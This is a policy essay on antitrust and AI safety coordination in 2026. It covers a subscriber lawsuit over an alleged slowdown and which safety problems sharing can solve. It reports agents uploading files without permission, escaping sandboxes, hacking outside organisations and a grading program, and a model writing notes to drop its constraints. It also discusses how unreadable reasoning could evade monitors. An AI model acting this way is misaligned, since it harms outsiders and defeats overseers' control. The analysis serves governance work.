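On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

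The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. Amodei called for coordination, and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed his essay the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter on pacing and a working group of company representatives that they say had met regularly since then.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing each company's responsibility with a collective agreement.

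They say subscribers lose money even if prices do not rise, because they pay the same for a product that improves more slowly. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and competition would have made the product 20% more useful, but an agreement held the improvement to 10%. At the same price per unit of usefulness, the less improved product would cost $18.33, so each subscriber is overcharged $1.67 a month. Tripling that gives $5 a month, or $600 million a year for 10 million subscribers.

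The plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement and that it made the products worse than they would otherwise have been. Public support for a slower pace may not be enough to prove an agreement, since the executives' replies set no limit on anyone's research. OpenAI did promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

The second point may be just as hard to prove. The plaintiffs concede that any effect has yet to appear in products. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had slowed innovation. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have been available without the agreements. The AI subscribers would similarly need to show which improvements they missed, and that a company had not delayed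 those improvements for its own reasons.

The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. What game theorists call common knowledge usually requires a public announcement, and the plaintiffs are using such announcements as evidence. A precise promise with a date and a penalty would reassure rivals more than vague support for pacing, but it would also be better evidence of an agreement in court.

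SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, a private alternative to court (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, a judge denied its request to separate but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court had scheduled an initial case conference for 23 December 2026.

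### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start giving the public more confidence without waiting for an exemption or a law. The two positions are compatible because Altman was promising only embedded evaluators, which require no agreement between companies.

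The companies may have asked for more than Amodei's essay suggests. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that large companies could use the two together to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left enough room to cooperate on safety, cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as an example, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

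Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, said existing laws covered "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and applied to AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

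Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from competition law. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July that would create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information. The bill would mostly protect companies when they do what already carries the least legal risk.

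*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The payoff model shows why a regulator might worry even if the companies are sincere. Suppose slowing down brings no safety benefit, so b and e are 0, but saves each developer 2 in research spending. If d is still 3 and g is still 1, a developer that slows down alone gets −1, but if both slow down, each gets 2. They would therefore welcome an agreement to slow down, and only their customers would lose. A regulator needs independent evidence about the danger to tell this agreement from one that makes people safer.

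David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes a similar objection to Amodei's proposed law. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of complying and small ones cannot, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports. This is a good reason not to impose the same audit on every company, but it is a weaker objection to Amodei's November proposal, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

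Official guidance could be a compromise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. In September, the Justice Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety. On 17 November, the most common view among the Chamber's experts was still that companies needed guidance but not an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby, but several of its experts were harder on the companies than Amodei would like. One said the major developers had shown they would not make AI safe unless they were regulated in advance.

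Agencies can issue guidance quickly and change it later, but they cannot use it to create a new exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already legally do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of threat data and testing, but companies have much less legal room to agree on a long pause.

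### Whether each company can be safe alone

Khan and Kanter's position works best if liability and existing law raise b, a developer's own benefit from a safeguard, enough that b − d exceeds the safeguard's cost. For a safeguard costing 6, liability would have to raise b from 4 to more than 7 to turn the enforcement problem into an assurance problem, and to more than 9 for each developer to adopt the safeguard without any confidence in the other.

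Courts may be able to provide that much incentive for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice or a leak of customer data, but not for a disaster that costs more than the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $30 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would leave society $70 billion better off. Victims may also be unable to prove which company's model caused the harm, and liability cannot compensate people who have died.

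The opposing view, that no company can bear the cost of slowing down alone, assumes that this cost exceeds b − d. The pauses Anthropic and OpenAI each made alone in 2026 are evidence against this view for short delays, though Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the companies' leaders cited their pauses when they asked for tighter rules.

Both views can be right about delays of different lengths. Suppose each week of delay lowers a developer's payoff by 0.15 and the other payoffs do not change. A six-week delay lowers it by 0.9, which is less than 1, so the developer would wait alone. A 12-week delay lowers it by 1.8 and creates an assurance problem, while a 26-week delay lowers it by 3.9 and creates an enforcement problem. In reality, a company that waits alone would probably lose more customers as the delay grew, so it would need its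 rivals to wait too at shorter delays than this calculation suggests.

Public evidence that rivals are also waiting could be enough for the 12-week delay. Independent evaluators could supply this evidence without the companies promising each other anything, although a court might still ask whether the companies had an unspoken agreement. A private agreement on the 26-week delay would need a penalty, and an agreement that penalizes a company for improving its product too quickly is the kind most likely to look like a cartel.

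An antitrust exemption would let companies agree to wait but would not make them, and a company that refused could keep racing. If Congress instead required every frontier developer to wait, they would not need an exemption, because each would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its rivals.

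## Which safety problems sharing solves and which need agreement

Developers need neither an antitrust exemption nor a new law to use a safeguard that each of them would adopt alone. Four questions help to separate the safety problems that a free tool can mostly solve from those that need assurance or enforceable rules:

- If every developer had the tool free tomorrow, would each use it out of self-interest?
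- Does one developer's use help if the others do not follow?
- Can outsiders see whether a developer uses it?
- Does using it cost time in the race?

If the answer to the first question is yes, it can be enough for one developer to release the tool without an agreement, as in the lowest cost range of the payoff model. If no working tool exists yet, developers first need to learn how to build one.

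When self-interest is not enough, developers willing to match their rivals' safeguards need to be able to see what those rivals are doing. A safeguard that causes delay usually raises both the loss from being careful alone and the gain from being the only one to skip it, which pushes developers towards an enforcement problem. For the public, the most important factor is whether a safeguard helps even if only one developer uses it, since this determines how much protection people get when only some companies adopt it.

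### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways separate efforts can produce a public good. Suppose three developers contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort. The public gets 15 if the total counts, 8 if only the largest effort counts, and 2 if only the smallest counts. When the middle developer raises its effort from 5 to 7, the public gains only if the total counts.

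The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to countries. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives the example of a missile system for diverting an asteroid, which one country could supply for everyone. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of most countries, though Monaco's emissions hardly matter. Eradicating polio depends on the country that makes the weakest effort, because every country has to get rid of the disease.

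Discovering a safety method is a best-effort good, since one team can find it and everyone else can copy it. But the protection from using it often depends on the developer who does the least. Suppose five AI models block 99% of dangerous requests and a sixth blocks 50%. The average is about 91%, but a misuser who can choose will pick the sixth model, if it is capable enough, and face only a 50% chance of being blocked. Improving the other five to 99.9% would make no difference to this person, while improving the sixth to 99% would cut the chance of a request getting through from 50% to 1%.

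Hirshleifer's own conclusion sounds more hopeful. He showed that, compared with goods that depend on total effort, people undersupply weakest-effort goods much less and best-effort goods more. Anyone who contributes less than the others to a weakest-effort good reduces what everyone gets, including themselves, whereas each person can wait for someone else to supply a best-effort good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in the laboratory.

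The result does not transfer easily to AI companies. The effort game described earlier also rewarded players according to the weakest effort, yet large groups still fell to the minimum. A developer may also profit from having the weakest filters, because it can attract customers that stricter companies turn away.

The shortage of best-effort goods is less of a worry when one party gains enough from such a good to supply it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues call such parties a "privileged group". A frontier developer that needs an auditing method for its own models is in this position, and once it has the method, publishing it takes comparatively little extra effort.

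### Methods for auditing a model's behaviour

Developers have selfish reasons to look for bad behaviour, because customers will not keep paying for a model that deceives them or ignores their instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes cases that OpenAI found during training or evaluation and disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, just to get a citation. Any company selling such an agent would want to catch this before its customers did.

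A company's audits help its own users even if no rival does any, and each audit takes hours rather than weeks. Outsiders can repeat an audit on a model that is on sale, but not on one the company uses only internally. To make auditing more visible, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends a law requiring frontier developers to publish summaries of their tests, issue regular risk reports, and regularly bring in independent evaluators.

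Free tools can solve much of the problem of how to audit models. But nobody can reliably keep models from recognising a test, and a developer still has to decide what to do about a bad result. Companies may also keep some of their best methods private. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety work can also advance capabilities, and a method that shows why an agent fails could help a competitor build a better one.

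Common standards would make audits easier to compare. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Besides agreeing on how to run audits, the body could agree on what should follow a failed one, which published software cannot settle.

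There is little public evidence of which competitors use Petri or anything as thorough, so it is debatable whether auditing is held back mainly by a lack of knowledge. If reviewers with inside access found that companies skipped audits they knew how to run whenever a launch was near, the main obstacle would be a lack of enforcement.

### Filters against biological misuse

A free filter would probably attract most companies that run models on their own computers, because such filters now need little extra computing power and hardly delay a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI already screen for dangerous biology. Anthropic exempts some trusted users, which lets legitimate researchers keep working. Outsiders can test a filter by trying to get round it.

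Partial adoption is much less useful for preventing misuse than for auditing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that one company's strong security offers limited protection if competitors release systems that bad actors can exploit. A careful developer still keeps its own model from helping, but someone determined to misuse AI can turn to another developer's model.

Openly downloadable models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's filter or retrain it to refuse fewer requests. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, it reasoned that this kind of biological danger came from large numbers of people having access to unguarded models. It thought they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak that worked on almost any request than through theft. An equally capable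 open model would give them the same access without a jailbreak or theft.

Filters on other models would then mainly delay easy access to dangerous capabilities. If open models became dangerously capable 12 months after the best closed ones, the delay would be about 12 months. Governments could use that time to get better at detecting outbreaks. For the most advanced biological threats, Anthropic plans to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them.

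A company that wants to publish its model could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data, so that anyone who gets around the model's safeguards would get less of this information from it. This might make the model worse at legitimate biology. Publishing a good way to filter the data would help developers who want to do so, but a developer that objected to the weaker performance could ignore the method.

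Sharing is thus nearly enough for careful companies that host their own models, but holdouts and capable open models require a common rule. People disagree about how urgent that rule is because they disagree about how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it. If a trial showed that unfiltered models gave beginners no significant help, the holdouts would matter much less for now. If removing dangerous material from training proved inexpensive and hard to reverse, publication could solve more of the problem.

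### Threat and incident reports

A testing tool can stay useful for years, but a warning about a new attack goes out of date once attackers change their methods. Developers therefore need a continuing exchange in which each sends and receives reports. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance has announced plans for one, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

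Every developer would gladly read such reports, but writing them takes staff time and may embarrass the company or help a competitor. Suppose six developers each discover 10 different attacks a month, and each report gives every other developer a benefit of 1 while its writer loses 2. If all six report everything, each gains 50 from the others' reports and loses 20 by writing its own, for a net 30. A developer that only reads while the other five report gets 50. If all six only read, there are no reports and they all get 0.

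The exchange could solve this enforcement problem by shutting out companies that do not contribute. A company that expected the others to take part would then get 30 by joining them and 0 by staying out. This would leave an assurance problem, which is much easier to solve. The exchange would then supply a club good, as defined at the start. Making every report public would remove this incentive to contribute, so openness is not always the best way to share. Publishing urgent warnings would still make sense, because small developers outside the club also need protection.

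A company has even less reason to report its own failures. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios, says many of the incidents under investigation in September were not public. That month, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing its models' misbehaviour. An analyst quoted by CBS News said it could push other developers to do the same, but noted that the process was "internal and voluntary".

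Existing laws have gaps too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

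Public health had a similar problem when SARS appeared. International rules required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and China kept the outbreak secret while it spread. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on the later regulations, which require countries to pass on warnings within a set time. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents, which let people in different countries understand a report without first arguing about its terms.

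Mengesha proposes that AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies file emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems. Each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Some might post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha thinks openness about these plans could improve coordination a good deal even without a binding commitment, because organisations would not have to guess how others would react in a crisis.

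Governments and companies have endorsed better reporting in principle. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a joint call in Paris on 9 November for independent assessments and better incident reports. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

A voluntary club may be enough for warnings about outside attackers, but a company's own failures probably require a legal duty to report them and an outsider to investigate. If SAFE's members regularly sent each other candid accounts of their own accidents, the case for a legal duty would be weaker.

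### Protection of model weights from theft

Model weights are among a developer's most valuable possessions, so every company has its own reasons to guard them. Free software and advice can help it stop criminals and correct careless mistakes. For example, Anthropic cites central control of outside applications and software updates as a precaution against opportunistic theft. A company loses little by adopting this precaution before its competitors do.

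Self-interest provides less protection against theft by a hostile state. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company can keep selling access while the public faces an attacker who has a model without safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a theft that would do 5 units of harm to the company and 50 to everyone else. Preventing it would avoid 5.5 units of expected harm, but only 0.5 of that would fall on the company. Strict security also slows research by limiting who can use the weights. And a thief needs only one copy, so among equally capable models, the risk depends mostly on the worst-guarded one.

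For its more demanding thresholds, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level four of RAND's five-level scale. Agreement can reduce this security burden, because developers under a common safety regime would not have to guard against one another.

How much the regime's members saved on security would depend on who joined. Suppose a company has three potential attackers with strengths of 3, 5 and 9, and its security spending must match the strength of the strongest attacker it has to stop. It would still have to spend 9 if the two weaker attackers joined the regime, but only 5 if the strongest joined. A regime of AI companies alone might therefore save its members little if a powerful state remained outside.

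Members would also need to trust one another's security, which outsiders can hardly judge from public information. A company that published its defences in full would help attackers, so an auditor would have to inspect them privately and publish only a conclusion.

Sharing can therefore provide most of the protection needed against ordinary thieves. Protecting against the most capable states is still difficult partly because nobody fully knows how to do it. The need for an agreement is disputable, because a new defence that stopped the best state hackers at a modest price would remove much of that need.

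### Containment of agents during testing

Developers test agents inside sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep an agent from affecting the outside world. In the summer of 2026, several agents escaped from them. CBS News reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic said the same month that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. According to GovAI, agents had also tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

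Amodei writes that OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Sharing makes this possible because a company can correct a weakness it has seen only in a competitor's report. The investigations that followed produced concrete lessons, though GovAI says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

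A company has a clear interest in containing its agents better, since it could face lawsuits and bad publicity if they attack outsiders. It may even accept delays to do so, as OpenAI did when it paused training. But much of the damage from such attacks falls on organisations that had no part in the test, so a developer acting alone may still spend too little on prevention.

Even a very good sandbox can fail when a company runs enough tests. The Free Press Journal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in a set of adversarial tests that gave it no other way to complete the task. In 100,000 such runs, it would try about 1,500 times. A sandbox that stopped 99% of those attempts would let 15 through, and one that stopped 99.9% would let one or two through.

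For now, containment is mostly a total-effort good. If one developer has fewer escapes, fewer outsiders suffer, whatever the other developers do. That would change if a single escape could cause a global disaster, because one careless company could then undo the work of all the others. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

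Outsiders rarely see a containment failure unless the developer or a victim reports it. The White House accord may help. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", all by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, though "internal" suggests that each company will write its own.

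Sharing a design for a safer sandbox would help a lot now, but more dangerous agents would require an enforceable minimum standard for all developers. People disagree about when that point will come. Some OpenAI employees reportedly regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, while others in the industry have limited confidence that they can prevent all such behaviour. If agents stopped escaping at companies that used the best available sandboxes, published engineering might be enough. Repeated escapes would suggest that developers do not yet know how to contain these agents, and would strengthen the case for keeping the most capable ones out of sandbox tests until someone does.

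### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. A person or another model can read this reasoning and sometimes catch a harmful plan early. For example, one of the models in OpenAI's September disclosures wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and to be "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", an obvious warning sign to a monitor that can read them.

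A developer might get better performance from a model that reasons by passing lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. Much of that capacity might be useless, but a model that used it well could think faster or more accurately, and nobody could simply read its reasoning.

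Developers have little reason to give up models with readable reasoning as long as those models perform as well as the alternatives. Developers can also learn from one another how to keep written reasoning honest. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to write innocent reasoning and still behave badly, so publishing a warning about this training method could help other developers avoid it. Public tests of whether a model really depends on the reasoning it writes would also help, and researchers can build them quickly with Petri.

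The obstacle would change if unreadable designs performed better. In the payoff model, if each percentage point of lost performance lowered a developer's payoff by 0.5, the developer would give up one point to keep its model readable whatever its rival did. A loss of four points would create an assurance problem, and a loss of eight would create an enforcement problem. The loss would also last as long as the developer kept its model readable, unlike a delay of a few weeks.

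A company that alone avoided unreadable reasoning could still monitor its own models, but its rivals would have trouble confirming its restraint. A customer who sees readable text cannot tell whether the model did its important thinking elsewhere. Even METR's team inside Anthropic may not see the models' architecture. An evaluator would need permission to confirm at least that the architecture has no unreadable channel for long chains of reasoning.

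The first level of OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence would concern people's ability to monitor models. A shared rule of this kind would be easiest to adopt before anyone had a profitable unreadable model to give up. How much the rule is needed is among the most contested questions here, because it depends on the size of a performance gap between readable and unreadable models that may never appear. Comparing the best designs of each kind, trained with the same computing power, would help settle the question. Progress in translating a model's internal numbers into reliable descriptions could make the rule less necessary, and anyone who achieved this could publish the method.

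### The pace of automated AI research

No free tool gives a developer a selfish reason to wait. Amodei writes that AI began advancing drastically faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. A developer that slows this process directly loses time.

A pause by one company also gives the public little extra time if close rivals don't pause too. Suppose the leader is 30 days ahead of the next developer and waits 60 days before using a new model for research. The rival reaches the same point after 30 days and starts using its own model without waiting, so the world gains at most 30 days. If both waited 60 days, it would gain 60.

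ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agree that AI development should slow down. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting that it would slow down or pause temporarily if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If it means this, it faces an assurance problem, and good evidence that its competitors had slowed down could be enough for it to do so too. That is plausible for a short delay, but a long one could create an enforcement problem, as in the earlier calculation.

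Evidence about the pace of progress is also slow to collect, since METR needed months of access to internal data to estimate it at one company. In a July letter quoted by Fortune (2026), employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Researchers could publish better methods for measuring progress, but developers would still have to let someone apply them.

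A government can enforce a delay. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions concerned access to particular models and were made with few published rules, so they don't show that a government can fairly pace research inside every company.

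The treaties on ozone and climate show that an agreement's rules can affect whether it works. Anomaly explains that the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply once enough others had signed. This discouraged free-riding and reassured each country that others would act. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries. Anomaly adds that the chemicals covered by Montreal had cheap substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels cost far more. In Montreal's case, cheap technology and a well-designed agreement each made the other more effective.

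Safety research could do something similar for pacing by shortening the necessary delay. Suppose three developers must each answer the same six safety questions before proceeding, and each question takes a team two months. Working separately, each developer needs 12 months, but if each answers two questions and publishes the results, all three finish in four months. At the earlier rate of 0.15 a week, the loss from the delay falls from about 7.8 to 2.6, which turns an enforcement problem into an assurance problem.

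Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. A pause in which nobody shared what they learned would waste part of that opportunity.

Still, the developers would have to agree to wait, or a law would have to make them. This conclusion is less open to dispute than the others, but it assumes that several companies remain close together and that moving first is an advantage. A developer with a long and well-documented lead could slow down on its own. If customers refused to buy from any company that rushed, competition would favour caution.

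### The seven problems compared

| Problem | Main obstacle | What release contributes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model's behaviour | Knowledge (contested) | A working method and common software | Tests that models cannot recognise, and agreement on how to respond to a bad result |
| Filters against biological misuse | The weakest capable model, especially if it is downloadable (contested) | A cheap filter for companies that host their own models | A rule for holdouts and dangerous open models |
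| Threat and incident reports | Companies benefit from reading reports more than from writing them | Common formats and first warnings | A continuing exchange, and a duty to report and investigate failures |
| Theft of model weights | Defence against powerful states, which is costly and partly unsolved (contested) | Protection against ordinary theft | Better defences, and a regime whose members need not guard against one another |
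| Containment of agents in tests | Harm to outsiders, and failures that nobody else sees (contested) | Better sandboxes and lessons from accidents | An enforceable minimum as agents become more dangerous |
| Readable reasoning | A possible performance advantage for unreadable designs (contested) | Training advice and tests of whether written reasoning is honest | A shared rule if unreadable designs perform better |
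| Pace of automated AI research | Enforcement, at least for long delays | Ways to measure progress, and research that shortens the necessary delay | A verified agreement or a law that binds every frontier developer |
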